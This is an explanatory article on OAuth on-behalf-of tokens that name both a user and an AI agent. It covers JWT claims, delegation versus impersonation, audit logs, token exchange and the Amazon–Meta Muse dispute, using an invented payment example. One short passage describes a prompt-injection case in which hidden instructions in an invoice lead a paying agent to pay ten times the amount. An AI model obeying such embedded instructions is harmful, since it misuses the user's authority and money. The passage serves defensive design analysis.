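# On-behalf-of tokens: recording both the user and the AI agent, and what the audit trail can show

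## Users, agents and access tokens

An on-behalf-of token is a digital credential that names both a user and the software acting for that user. Such tokens have become more important with AI agents, programs usually driven by a language model that choose and take actions for a person or an organisation. To pay a bill, for example, an agent has to call someone else's computer system and present a credential, which can name the user, the agent, or both. If something goes wrong, an investigator works largely from the records these systems keep, which can include only the names the systems received.

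The following example is invented and recurs throughout. Alice is an accounts clerk at a small firm, with permission to make payments from the firm's bank account. She tells her assistant agent to pay a supplier's invoice of €480. The assistant passes the task to a payment sub-agent (an agent called by another agent instead of by the user), which sends a request to the bank's payment service. The bank pays €4,800. The firm deploys and runs both agents, which makes it the operator. An agent vendor wrote the software, and a model developer trained the language model inside it. The extra zero was added somewhere between Alice's keyboard and the bank, but the example leaves open where.

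### Access tokens

Alice could let the assistant pay by giving it her banking password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with sharing passwords this way. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gains far more access than the task needs. The user cannot revoke one program's access without changing the password, which revokes access for every other program that uses it. The OAuth 2.0 standard replaces the password with an access token, a credential that permits certain actions for a limited time.

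OAuth separates four roles. Alice is the "resource owner", the party able to grant access. The assistant is the "client", an application that makes requests with her authorization. The authorization server checks identities and permissions and issues tokens. The payment service is the "resource server", which receives a token, checks it and carries out the request. One organisation may run both servers, as the bank does in the example.

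Typically, the assistant sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the access, so the assistant never sees her password. The server sends back a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The assistant then attaches the token to its request. An agent can also obtain a token with its own credentials, without a user taking part. Hardt calls this the client credentials grant and intends it mainly for software that acts on its own behalf or under a prior arrangement.

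AI agents largely use the same framework. The Model Context Protocol is a leading way of connecting language models to outside tools. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, reports that the protocol's community has converged on OAuth 2.1, a later version of the framework.

### What a signed token contains

To a computer an access token is a string of characters. The string can be a bare reference that somebody has to look up, or it can carry the authorization details inside it. Many commercial systems use the JSON Web Token (JWT) for tokens that carry their own details. Decoded, an invented one for Alice might read:

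```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "client_id": "firm-assistant",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "a41c09"
}
```

Each line is a claim, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define as "a piece of information asserted about a subject". The claims in Alice's token work as follows:

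- `iss`, the issuer, is the authorization server that produced the token.
- `sub`, the subject, is the party whom the token is about, here Alice.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that may accept the token. Any other service must refuse it.
- `client_id` is the application that obtained the token.
- `scope` lists the kinds of action that the token permits.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here they lie five minutes apart.
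- `jti` is an identifier unique to this token.

Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, the standard for access tokens in this format, requires all of these except `scope`, which should appear whenever the request asked for one. Alice's token contains no amount, so a scope of `payments:create` covers a payment of €4,800 as well as one of €480.

The authorization server signs the token before issuing it. The signed token has three parts separated by full stops: a header that gives the signing method, the claims, and the signature. With the method that Bertocci recommends, the server uses a private key to compute the signature from the header and the claims, and the service verifies it with the matching public key. Verification fails if anyone has altered a claim, so a valid signature shows that the claims are the ones the authorization server issued. It doesn't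 show that they are true. Anyone who holds the token can read the claims unless the server also encrypts it.

Real tokens are harder to read than Alice's. In Bertocci's example, the subject is `5ba552d67` and the client is `s6BhdRkqt3`, and someone has to look up both strings to find out what they identify. Where tracking is a concern, Bertocci advises authorization servers to use a different `sub` for the same person at each service, or even in every token. This protects the user's privacy, but the bank may then have a string that only the issuer can match to a person.

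The subject of a token need not be a person. If an agent obtains a token through the client credentials grant, `sub` should identify the agent's own application. Bertocci warns that a malicious developer could exploit this by registering an application under the same identifier as a highly privileged user, so that a service checking only `sub` would treat the application as that user.

Before it acts, the payment service has to confirm that the header marks the string as an access token, that the issuer is the one it expects, that the audience includes the service, that the signature is valid and that the token has not expired. It should then compare the request with the token's scope and whatever else it knows. A bank might well apply a payment limit at that point, but Bertocci leaves such rules to each service.

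### Bearer tokens

None of these checks establishes who sent the token, because it is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The sender places the token in a line of the request, after the words `Authorization: Bearer`, and does not have to prove that it holds a cryptographic key.

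Token theft is the obvious danger, and a short token lifetime limits it. The sample response in Jones and Hardt's document gives a token 3,600 seconds, though the two timestamps in Bertocci's example are about 245 days apart. An innocent handover also causes trouble for an investigator. Suppose the assistant gives Alice's token to the payment sub-agent. The service's checks all pass, and the `client_id` is still `firm-assistant`, although another program sent the request.

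An ordinary token contains a user and a client, but it does not show who acted for whom. The `client_id` identifies the program that obtained the token, and a different program may have used it.

### What the service writes down

Services keep logs, files to which they add an entry for each event of a given kind. An entry that someone may later use as evidence is an audit record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalogue of security controls, one of which sets out what an audit record should establish. *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, Open Security Architecture's version of that control, lists the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of "any individuals, subjects, or objects/entities associated with the event". A strict reader could take that last phrase to require the record to identify both Alice and the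 agent, but the accompanying guidance refers to "user or process identifiers", and many readers would think one identifier enough.

The UK Department for Education's list of what to record in application logs includes a timestamp, the application's name, the action, and the user who performed it, identified by either an IP address or a user ID. The list has no separate entry for a program acting on that user's instructions.

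Some systems can record a second party. CloudTrail, the log of requests to Amazon's cloud services, describes the requester in a block called `userIdentity`. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a request made on behalf of a user of AWS's central sign-on system produces an `onBehalfOf` field with that user's ID. In another AWS example, an outside product provider has temporary access to a customer's account. The log entry shows the role the provider used and, in a field named `invokedByDelegate`, the provider's account number. That field identifies the provider's account but not the program.

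These documents describe what a log should or can hold, but there is less evidence about what services actually record. South thinks services often log an agent's call in a way that can't be distinguished from the user's own action. This is the judgement of people who build identity systems, and they give no count of how often it happens.

### Five things called "the agent"

Adding "the agent" to a log entry sounds simple until somebody has to choose what to write in the field. In the example the phrase could denote any of these:

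| Meaning | In the example | What might identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | The payment sub-agent as the vendor ships it | Product name and version |
| Running instance | The copy that started up to handle Alice's invoice | A process or session identifier |
| Model | The language model that chose the sub-agent's actions | Model name and version |
| Registered account | The account under which the sub-agent logs in | Client ID or service-account name |
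| Operator | The firm | Company name or customer number |

The same account or product name can easily cover different instances, models or instructions. A firm may run forty instances of an agent under one account. The vendor may replace the model overnight while the account name stays the same, and a second firm may run the same product with quite different instructions.

If a log entry identifies the agent, it usually does so by its registered account, because that is the identifier the token supplies. Hardt describes a client identifier as a string representing the registration details that the client provided, so it can be traced only to an entry in the authorization server's files. The identifier is even weaker evidence for programs installed on a user's device. Hardt assumes that others can extract any secret such a program contains, and forbids authorization servers to rely on its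 authentication as proof of which program is calling.

Agents make the registration record even less informative. Some services let any program register itself automatically, and South points out that this creates clients with no link to a developer or an accountable organisation. South calls the bare client ID "uninformative" and proposes adding the model, provider and version. Some logs do record the product, but not always where an investigator would look for an actor. AWS's *Event attributes*, for example, lists the application's name and version under "where".

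In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, about client identifiers that don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one particular instance of it. She asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent, and doubts that every party needs every answer. She suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. For that purpose, an identifier needs to lead to a party that can be liable for a payment, such as a firm, and not just to a running process. An engineer trying to find out how an extra zero got into the payment would instead start with the instance and the model, and would get little help from the firm's name.

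### One payment, three log lines

What the bank has on file about the €4,800 depends on the token it received and on which claims it chose to log. If the token had Alice as its subject and the bank logged only the subject, the entry reads:

```
2026-10-07T10:02:11Z payment.create EUR 4800.00 success user=alice
```

The bank's entry would be the same if Alice had typed 4,800 into its website herself. She may insist that she asked for €480, and her assistant's conversation history may support her, but the bank's entry doesn't show that an assistant was involved, so it can't establish whether Alice made the payment or software made it under her name.

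Now suppose that the sub-agent had obtained a token in its own right, through its service account:

```
2026-10-07T10:02:11Z payment.create EUR 4800.00 success user=svc-payment-agent
```

Software clearly sent the request, but it is unclear whose instruction the account acted on. Every clerk in the firm may use the same sub-agent, which may also run scheduled payments that nobody asked for that day.

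The bank can also receive a token that names both, with Alice as its subject and the sub-agent in an actor claim, a separate entry for the party now acting for the subject:

```
2026-10-07T10:02:11Z payment.create EUR 4800.00 success user=alice actor=svc-payment-agent
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this arrangement delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the agent from the user. The investigator can now identify a person and a program, and ask the firm for the records of each. But the record does not show the assistant between them or the amount Alice gave it. The investigator therefore cannot tell from this record whether Alice authorized a payment of €4,800 or, if she did not, which of the two agents changed the amount.

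## Acting as the user and acting for the user

When the payment sub-agent sends a request to the bank, it can act as Alice (impersonation), for Alice (delegation), or on its own authority. The usual definitions of impersonation and delegation come from section 1.1 of the token exchange standard that Jones and colleagues published in January 2020. A program impersonates Alice when it has all her rights "within some defined rights context" and nobody in that context can tell it from her. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it represents Alice, who may have given it some of her rights.

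Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonation token that is restricted in scope or time, or that works only once. Impersonation differs from delegation in what the token shows its recipient, and how much the agent may do is set separately. The authorization server may have identified the sub-agent when it requested the token, and may have logged the request, while the token that reaches the payment service identifies only Alice. The bank runs both servers, so an investigator who finds no trace of the sub-agent in the payment log might still find its name in the log of issued tokens.

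"Delegation" also has a looser meaning. Jones and colleagues themselves describe an access token as representing "a delegated authorization decision", since somebody has decided to let a program do something. In that sense, the ordinary token with Alice as `sub` and `firm-assistant` as `client_id` is already delegation. Under the stricter definition it is a borderline case, because the token identifies a program but doesn't record that the program acts for Alice. From here on, "delegation" has the strict meaning.

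### Hard cases

If Alice gives the assistant her banking password, the bank sees a normal login and the assistant has every right she has. This is impersonation, and it leaves less evidence than an impersonation token would, because no authorization server issued anything to the assistant and so there is no issuing log to check.

A browser agent doesn't need Alice's password. Once she has logged in, the bank's website recognizes her by a cookie, a piece of data that her browser sends with each request. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie, so its clicks look like hers, and there is no access token to which the agent's name could be added. The two can even share one payment, with Alice choosing the supplier, the agent filling in the amount, and Alice pressing the button. South warns that such agents bypass the authorization controls built for programs that call a service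 directly.

Suppose the firm's director signs a power of attorney allowing a human assistant, Ben, to make payments for her. When Ben signs his own name at the bank's counter and shows the document, he is acting under delegation. If he goes home and logs in with the director's password, he is impersonating her, although he has the same authority to pay as he did at the counter. So someone can impersonate a user and still have permission to act for them. Visible delegation doesn't prove permission either, since Ben could have forged the document.

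The last case is a scheduled job. Alice set up an agent to pay the office rent on the first of each month, then left the firm in September. On 1 October the agent pays again. Jones and colleagues provide for absent users by allowing an authorization server to issue a refresh token, a credential for obtaining further access tokens. They also note that a token exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one, and that whether a revocation is passed on depends on the system. Closing Alice's account may therefore not stop the payments, and the bank may continue to record `user=alice actor=svc-payment-agent`.

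Formally this is still delegation, but Alice has no authority left to delegate. If the firm wants to keep paying the rent this way, running the job under the agent's own account, with the firm's approval on file, would be more accurate. South expects some agents to alternate between working independently and working for a user, so one program may need both arrangements.

### "Quoting" and "for"

Ben's document and Alice's departure raise the question of what evidence supports a delegation. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic that covers how one party comes to believe that another is making a request on someone's behalf.

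In this logic, `A says s` means that party A makes the statement s, which can be a command. `B|A`, pronounced "B quoting A", stands for B speaking on A's behalf, with or without proof that A has delegated anything. By definition, `(B|A) says s` if B says that A says s. For Abadi and colleagues, the stronger statement `(B for A) says s` holds only if B quotes A as saying s and A has made B a delegate.

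Let A be Alice, B the payment sub-agent, and r the request "pay the supplier €4,800". To keep things simple, suppose that Alice deals with the sub-agent directly. The bank receives a message signed with the sub-agent's key, along with a certificate signed by Alice, and reasons as follows:

```
1. B says (A says r)        the signed request
2. (B|A) says r             from 1, by the definition of quoting
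3. A says (B serves A)      Alice's certificate: B is her delegate
4. B serves A               the bank trusts Alice about her delegates
5. (B for A) says r         from 2 and 4
```

The bank then checks its access control list, which names the parties it will obey on r, and pays if the list includes `B for A`. Without the certificate, the bank cannot get past line 2. It could still obey `B|A`, but Abadi and colleagues consider a scheme without certificates unsatisfactory in general.

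Line 5 depends on an imaginary party, D, whose only job is to vouch for delegations. Abadi and colleagues define `B for A` as `(B ∧ D)|A`, meaning that B and D both quote A. They take `B serves A` to mean that D will back B whenever B quotes A. Line 2 then gives `(D|A) says r`, and together the two statements give `((B ∧ D)|A) says r`, which is line 5.

In the derivation, `A says r` appears only inside the sub-agent's statement about Alice, so it is never established as a fact. Her certificate shows that the sub-agent is her delegate but doesn't include an amount, so the bank still can't conclude that she asked for €4,800. A certificate limited to payments of up to €500 would have stopped this payment. Abadi and colleagues limit what a delegate can do by having the user first take on a restricted role, and Howell and Kotz later extended the logic to cover restricted delegations in *An Access-Control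 Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*.

Abadi and colleagues also considered a case like the rent payment. They worried that a delegation certificate might remain valid long after the user had stopped using a machine, giving an attacker time to abuse it. They therefore added a second key, which the machine deletes when the user leaves, so that the certificate can no longer be used even though it is still valid.

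Jones and colleagues designed the actor claim to express that delegation has occurred, so a token that names both parties is meant to express "for" rather than "quoting". Unlike in the derivation, though, Alice has not signed anything that the bank can see. The authorization server has signed a statement about her and the sub-agent, so it has the role of D. The bank can reach line 5 if it trusts the server about delegations.

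That conclusion is only as reliable as the server's checks. Jones and colleagues leave most of these checks to each deployment, including whether a program must prove its identity before exchanging a token. One server may have asked Alice to approve the sub-agent, and another may have relied on the sub-agent's statement that she had, yet both could issue tokens with identical claims. In the second case, the bank has only a quotation, even though the server signed the token. Abadi and colleagues remarked that it is perhaps better if D isn't a real server, because then nobody can attack it. An authorization server can be attacked, and an attacker who controls it can invent delegations.

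Bearer tokens add another weakness, because anyone who obtains one can use it. In a scheme that Abadi and colleagues describe, at most A and B know the secret key. The service learns B's name only from A's certificate, and B doesn't prove its identity to the service. Either A or B could have sent the request, so Abadi and colleagues write the result as `A on B`, which they define as "A, or B for A". With a bearer token, the bank knows even less about who sent the request.

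### The confused deputy

A service may also need both names to decide whether to act. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic example, which involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, on a commercial system with many users. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it wrote their debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records, even though the user had no permission to write to that file.

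The payment sub-agent can make the same mistake if it uses its own service account. Suppose this service account can pay from any of the firm's bank accounts, including payroll. A clerk with no access to payroll asks the sub-agent to make a payment from the payroll account. The bank checks the permissions of `svc-payment-agent` and pays. If the token had also named the clerk, the bank could have refused.

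The agent's identity also matters for permission. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that refuses to let a workstation read a user's files because the workstation is known to be malicious, even though the user has logged in on it. The server may also give a trusted machine more access than the user has, by letting it read a program that the user may run but not see. They write that "the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention", so what B can do for A depends on what services choose to allow. The bank might let Alice pay up to €10,000 herself but only €1,000 through an agent. It would then have refused the €4,800 payment, provided it could see both names.

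Hardy himself argued for a different remedy, capabilities, which are credentials that identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and since the user had none for the billing file, the compiler could not have overwritten it by mistake. This avoids checking names. But Abadi and colleagues point out that transferable capabilities are hard to contain and that the service never checks whether B is a reasonable delegate for A.

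Naming both the user and the agent in a token won't stop every attempt to trick the agent into misusing its authority. Suppose Alice asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains hidden instructions to pay ten times the amount. Alice and the agent are both allowed to make payments, so a check of both their permissions passes. The token doesn't name the supplier, whose text misled the agent.

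### Earlier systems

The same choice came up in several older systems. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, by Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, describes a working system in which an identity could include a delegation and the operating system checked credentials using the rules of a formal logic.

Kerberos, which many companies use for logins on their internal networks, issues tickets that work somewhat like tokens. In its original form of delegation, a user forwards a general-purpose ticket to a service, which can then act as her almost anywhere. Constrained delegation, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Server 2003, lets a web server obtain a ticket in the user's name, but only for services an administrator has listed. The receiving service applies the user's permissions, so this is limited impersonation, although Microsoft's tickets can also carry a list of the services the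 request came through.

According to Jones and colleagues, earlier web services exchanged tokens using WS-Trust. WS-Trust has two request elements with easily confused names. By the usual convention, a program puts the user's token in `ActAs` to request a token about both itself and the user, or in `OnBehalfOf` to request a token about the user alone. An on-behalf-of token as defined here therefore corresponds to `ActAs`.

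### The case for impersonation

Impersonation is popular partly because it works with old services. An accounting system that expects one username still receives one, and the firm's existing rules about who may pay what apply to the agent without anyone writing new ones. Impersonation also prevents the payroll mistake above, because an agent that acts as the clerk has no more access than the clerk. Perplexity made a similar argument when Amazon objected to its AI shopping agent, Comet. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, the company maintained that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

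The compatibility argument is weaker for services that accept tokens, because the JSON Web Token standard requires software to ignore claims it doesn't understand unless an application specifies otherwise. An old service can typically accept a token with an actor claim, apply Alice's permissions and log her name as before. Newer services can log both Alice and the agent, and set extra limits for agents. Those limits may be needed because the firm chose Alice's permissions for a person who pays a few invoices a day and would probably notice an extra zero in an amount.

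The argument for impersonation is stronger for ordinary websites, which often give customers a login page but no way to present a token that names an agent. An agent may then have to impersonate the user to work without the website's cooperation. A website can also refuse to serve an agent that identifies itself.

### Amazon and Meta

This happened in September 2026 with Muse, a personal agent that Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says can work on a person's behalf across the apps they use daily. Muse runs on a cloud computer that Meta provides for each user. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent* explains that Muse uses a service's API if there is one and otherwise uses the website through a browser.

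On 20 September, twelve days after the launch, Amazon began blocking Muse from its store. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Shoppers saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted.

Amazon complained that Meta had not told it that the Muse AI agent would use its marketplace, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* quotes Amazon's objection to an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Amazon compared shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which usually have agreements with the restaurants and airlines they deal with.

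Meta's account comes mainly from what it published at launch, before Amazon blocked Muse. Meta said that Muse could use people's passwords without seeing them and that Muse asked users to confirm purchases. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, a separate program on the user's cloud computer stores the credentials, the agent works with placeholders, and a component called Sentinel swaps in the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. In a passage about data policy and advertising, Meta also wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

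Meta's and Amazon's accounts of the credentials largely agree, but the companies disagree about the danger. Meta says the user's cloud computer stores the credentials, and Amazon objects to that storage. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design and no published evidence from Amazon for its claim about security and privacy risks.

Muse was impersonating the shopper, as the token exchange standard defines the term, because it used the shopper's login and did not identify itself. Amazon still distinguished Muse's sessions from other customers' and showed Muse a different page, though it has not explained how. A site can detect an agent from other signs even when the agent presents the same credentials as its user.

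Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in each web request. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. Any program could send the same text. Amazon would have a login as evidence of the shopper's identity, but only an unsupported statement of the agent's identity. This is weaker evidence than the calculus requires for "quoting", where the service has at least verified that B is speaking, and far weaker than it requires for "for".

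In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on 4 August 2026 that, under the federal anti-hacking law, the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, as Search Engine Journal points out. The court did not decide what would follow if Perplexity controlled the agent in a way that gave the company entry to Amazon's servers, which may matter for Muse because it runs in the cloud. The ruling also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Amazon has since amended its complaint, and on 20 November *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge thought at least one claim might be viable.

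Amazon also has commercial reasons to care about agents. The Paypers put Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at more than $68 billion, which depends on people looking at its pages. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, identifies itself to other brands' websites and lets them opt out.

Amazon and Meta have since held several rounds of talks about connecting Muse directly to Amazon's store, but had not reached an agreement, Fortune reported on 25 November, according to Jolyen in *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration*. A direct connection could let Muse present a token that names both the shopper and itself, but the reported sticking points are search results, advertising and Amazon's relationship with its customers.

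## How one token names both the user and the agent

A program usually obtains a token that names both the user and itself by exchanging tokens it already holds. In the standard procedure, called token exchange, the program sends those tokens to an authorization server, which returns a new one. Jones and colleagues' main example is a web service that has received a user's token and needs another, often with narrower permissions, to call a backend service. They did not design the procedure for AI agents.

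To keep to one agent, suppose that Alice's assistant pays the supplier itself instead of passing the task to the payment sub-agent.

### One exchange, line by line

The assistant starts with two tokens from the bank's authorization server. The subject token is about Alice:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://login.bank.example",
  "scope": "payments:create payments:read",
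  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "a41c10",
  "may_act": { "sub": "firm-assistant" }
}
```

This token's audience is the authorization server, so the payment service would refuse it. Its scope covers making and viewing payments, and it expires at 10:05, five minutes after the server issued it. The last line names the assistant as a party that may act for Alice.

The actor token is about the assistant:

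```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "firm-assistant",
  "aud": "https://login.bank.example",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

At 10:02 the assistant sends both to the server. Here is the request, with the credentials abbreviated and the special characters left readable:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.bank.example
Authorization: Basic (client ID and secret of firm-assistant)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
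resource=https://payments.bank.example
scope=payments:create
subject_token=(the token about Alice)
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
actor_token=(the token about the assistant)
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The `grant_type` marks this as a token exchange, `resource` is the address where the assistant wants to use the new token, and the two `_type` lines give the format of each token. A request must include the grant type, the subject token and the subject token's type, but the actor token is optional. A program that lists several services and several scopes is asking for every scope at every service. Jones and colleagues warn that servers are more likely to reject such broad requests.

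The server then verifies the assistant's client ID and secret. The standard makes this step optional, but without it anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. Because both tokens are signed, the server validates them by checking each one's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. It can also compare the `may_act` line with the subject of the actor token. Finally, it decides whether its policy allows this program this scope at this service. If a token is invalid or unacceptable, the server returns `invalid_request`. If it will not issue a token for that service, it should return `invalid_target`.

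In this case everything passes, and the server issues a new token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "client_id": "firm-assistant",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1791367320,
  "exp": 1791370920,
  "jti": "b72e15",
  "act": { "sub": "firm-assistant" }
}
```

Compared with the subject token:

- `iss` is the same, because one server issued both. If the subject token had come from another organisation's server, this line would have changed.
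- `sub` is still Alice, the party for whom the assistant acts.
- `aud` is now the payment service.
- `client_id` is new and identifies the program that requested the exchange.
- `scope` no longer includes viewing payments, because the assistant didn't ask for it.
- `iat` and `exp` give the new token a lifetime of its own, from 10:02 to 11:02.
- `jti` is a fresh identifier with no relation to the old one.
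- `act` is the actor claim and names the assistant.
- `may_act` is gone. It stated who was eligible to act, and `act` now states who is acting.

The value of `act` is a set of claims that must all concern the actor's identity, so an expiry time or audience inside it would have no meaning. Any limit on what the assistant may do therefore has to come from the token's scope or the bank's own rules. When the bank applies those rules, it has to consider both the token's main claims and the current actor, so it can enforce a lower payment limit for agents than for Alice. If the assistant passed the task on, the server could nest one actor claim inside another.

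### When the server leaves the agent out

The assistant could send the same request without the actor token. Jones and colleagues give an example of such a request and comment that "delegation is impossible with only a subject_token and no actor_token". The token that the server issues in their example has a subject, a scope and an audience but no actor, so whoever uses it is impersonating the subject.

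The request contains evidence about only one party. The server may know which program is calling, if that program proved its identity, but the caller may not be the party that will act. It could be a gateway that collects tokens for dozens of agents. In Jones and colleagues' example, the caller does not authenticate at all, so the server has no second name to record.

Their comment is a little too strong as a general rule, because a server may have information about the agent from another source. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal for making actor claims consistent, lists several other grounds on which a server may add one, including a record of the user's consent, a delegation registered in advance and a policy rule. If a program sends no actor token, the server needs another such ground to add the claim.

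An actor token shows that the assistant has a valid credential, but that doesn't establish a delegation either, because any program registered with the bank could obtain an actor token and send it with a stolen copy of Alice's token. With `may_act`, the issuer of Alice's token states in advance who is eligible to act for her, so a thief's program would fail the comparison unless it also had the assistant's credentials.

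However, Jones and colleagues say only that a server can use `may_act`, so an auditor cannot assume that the server did. The `may_act` claim covers impersonation as well as delegation and, like the token's scope, does not limit the amount. Whether and how Alice agreed to it is a separate matter.

Even if the request includes an actor token and `may_act` matches, the server may issue a token that names only Alice. Jones and colleagues standardised the request and the response, but left this choice and the question of who trusts whom to the server's policy because they expected deployments to differ. They also tell implementers to include only the data a token needs, and whether that includes the agent's name may vary between deployments.

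The server's response has no field showing whether it chose delegation or impersonation. It contains the token, its type, usually its lifetime, and its scope if that differs from the request. Programs normally treat the token as an unreadable string, so the assistant could ask for delegation, receive an impersonation token and pay the supplier without anyone at the firm noticing the difference. To find out, the firm's engineers would have to decode the token or ask the server to describe it, a procedure called introspection. The server's description can include the actor claim.

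### Revoking the old token

In the invented exchange above, the new token expires 57 minutes after the subject token. The gap is 59 minutes in the delegation example that Jones and colleagues give. They describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the tokens. The server may consider the subject token's expiry when it sets the new token's expiry, but extending the subject token later has no effect on the new one. An exchange also doesn't use up the subject token, so the assistant could exchange Alice's token repeatedly until 10:05 and get another hour of access each time.

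Suppose Alice notices the extra zero at 10:10 and asks the bank to cancel the token she gave the assistant. That token has already expired, so cancelling it does nothing. The assistant's new token still works until 11:02 if the payment service checks only its signature and expiry. For the bank to stop the new token sooner, the authorization server needs to record which token it was exchanged for, and the payment service needs to check with the server that the token is still valid. The standard doesn't require the record or the check.

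Shorter token lifetimes reduce the problem. In another example, the new token lasts one minute, so there is little need to revoke it. But a server can undo this benefit by issuing a refresh token with the exchange, as it might for the rent payments.

The loose link also affects the audit trail. The standard defines no claim for the old token's identifier, so token `b72e15` contains no reference to `a41c10`. To find which login led to the €4,800 payment, an investigator needs an entry in the authorization server's log that contains both identifiers.

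### Does the client ID already name the agent?

The new token names the assistant twice, in `client_id` and in `act`. Every access token in Bertocci's format already has a `client_id`, and many systems rely on it or on `azp`, a similar claim that identifies the program a server issued the token to. If each agent has its own registration, calls services directly and stays within one organisation, the client ID is enough to identify the agent, and the bank could log it today without a new standard.

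McGuinness calls this practice implicit delegation and says it fails when several agents share one registration, when a request passes through an intermediary, or when a token enters another organisation where the registration means little. In each case, the client ID no longer identifies the party that acted.

A more basic problem is that programs have client IDs whether or not they make decisions. Suppose the firm also has a bookkeeping program in which Alice types each amount and presses a button. Its tokens contain `alice` and the program's client ID, just like a token for an agent. If an auditor treated every client ID as an actor, payments Alice entered herself would look like an agent's work. McGuinness therefore forbids servers to add an actor claim merely because the subject and the client differ.

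His draft, known as the Actor Profile, also specifies what an actor claim should contain. Under it, the relevant part of Alice's token might read:

```
  "sub": "alice",
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "client_id": "firm-assistant",
  "client_profile": "service ai_agent",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
    "sub": "assistant-run-7f3",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
```

Here the client ID identifies a registration that all copies of the firm's assistant share, and `act` identifies the copy that handled Alice's invoice. The profile requires an `iss` inside `act`, though the token exchange standard does not. This `iss` identifies the naming system that the actor's name belongs to, because two firms could each have an agent called `firm-assistant`. It need not be the server that issued the token, so an auditor who assumes it is could ask the wrong organisation for records.

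A companion draft defines the two `profile` claims. `sub_profile` gives the type of the subject, or of the actor when the claim appears inside `act`, and `client_profile` gives the type of the client. If an actor has no `sub_profile`, a service that sets rules by type must treat it as unclassified and should apply its stricter rules. An `ai_agent` label lets the bank separate agents from scheduled scripts in its records, but it does not identify an agent's model or instructions.

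An actor claim still contains only what the issuer put there. If the bank's server copies the client ID into `act`, as in the first example, the only new information is that the server treats this as a delegation. That is useful, but an investigator can't use it to determine which copy of the assistant ran.

The claim also doesn't show who sent the request, because an on-behalf-of token can be a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use. The Actor Profile supports an existing remedy, the `cnf` claim, which identifies a cryptographic key. The key must belong to the current actor, and the sender must prove that it holds the key. A program that stole Alice's new token could not use it without also stealing the assistant's key.

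The Actor Profile is an individual draft, not a standard. McGuinness published version 00 on 30 April 2026, and it was due to expire on 1 November. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes a series of extra meetings that the OAuth working group held that autumn on agents and related questions. She cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it.

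### Software or instance

Flanagan describes a discussion of client identifiers that bears on the choice between `firm-assistant` and `assistant-run-7f3`. It took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco, where the OAuth group held a joint session with the Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group, which works on identities for running programs. When the OAuth standard appeared in 2012, a client was typically an application that a developer registered once. An agent, however, may run as hundreds of short-lived copies, and a copy may start others.

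At a June meeting, the OAuth group considered whether WIMSE's identities could replace separate proposals for agents (IETF, 2026). According to the minutes, one of these proposals is somewhat different because it has an instance identifier separate from the "class identifier".

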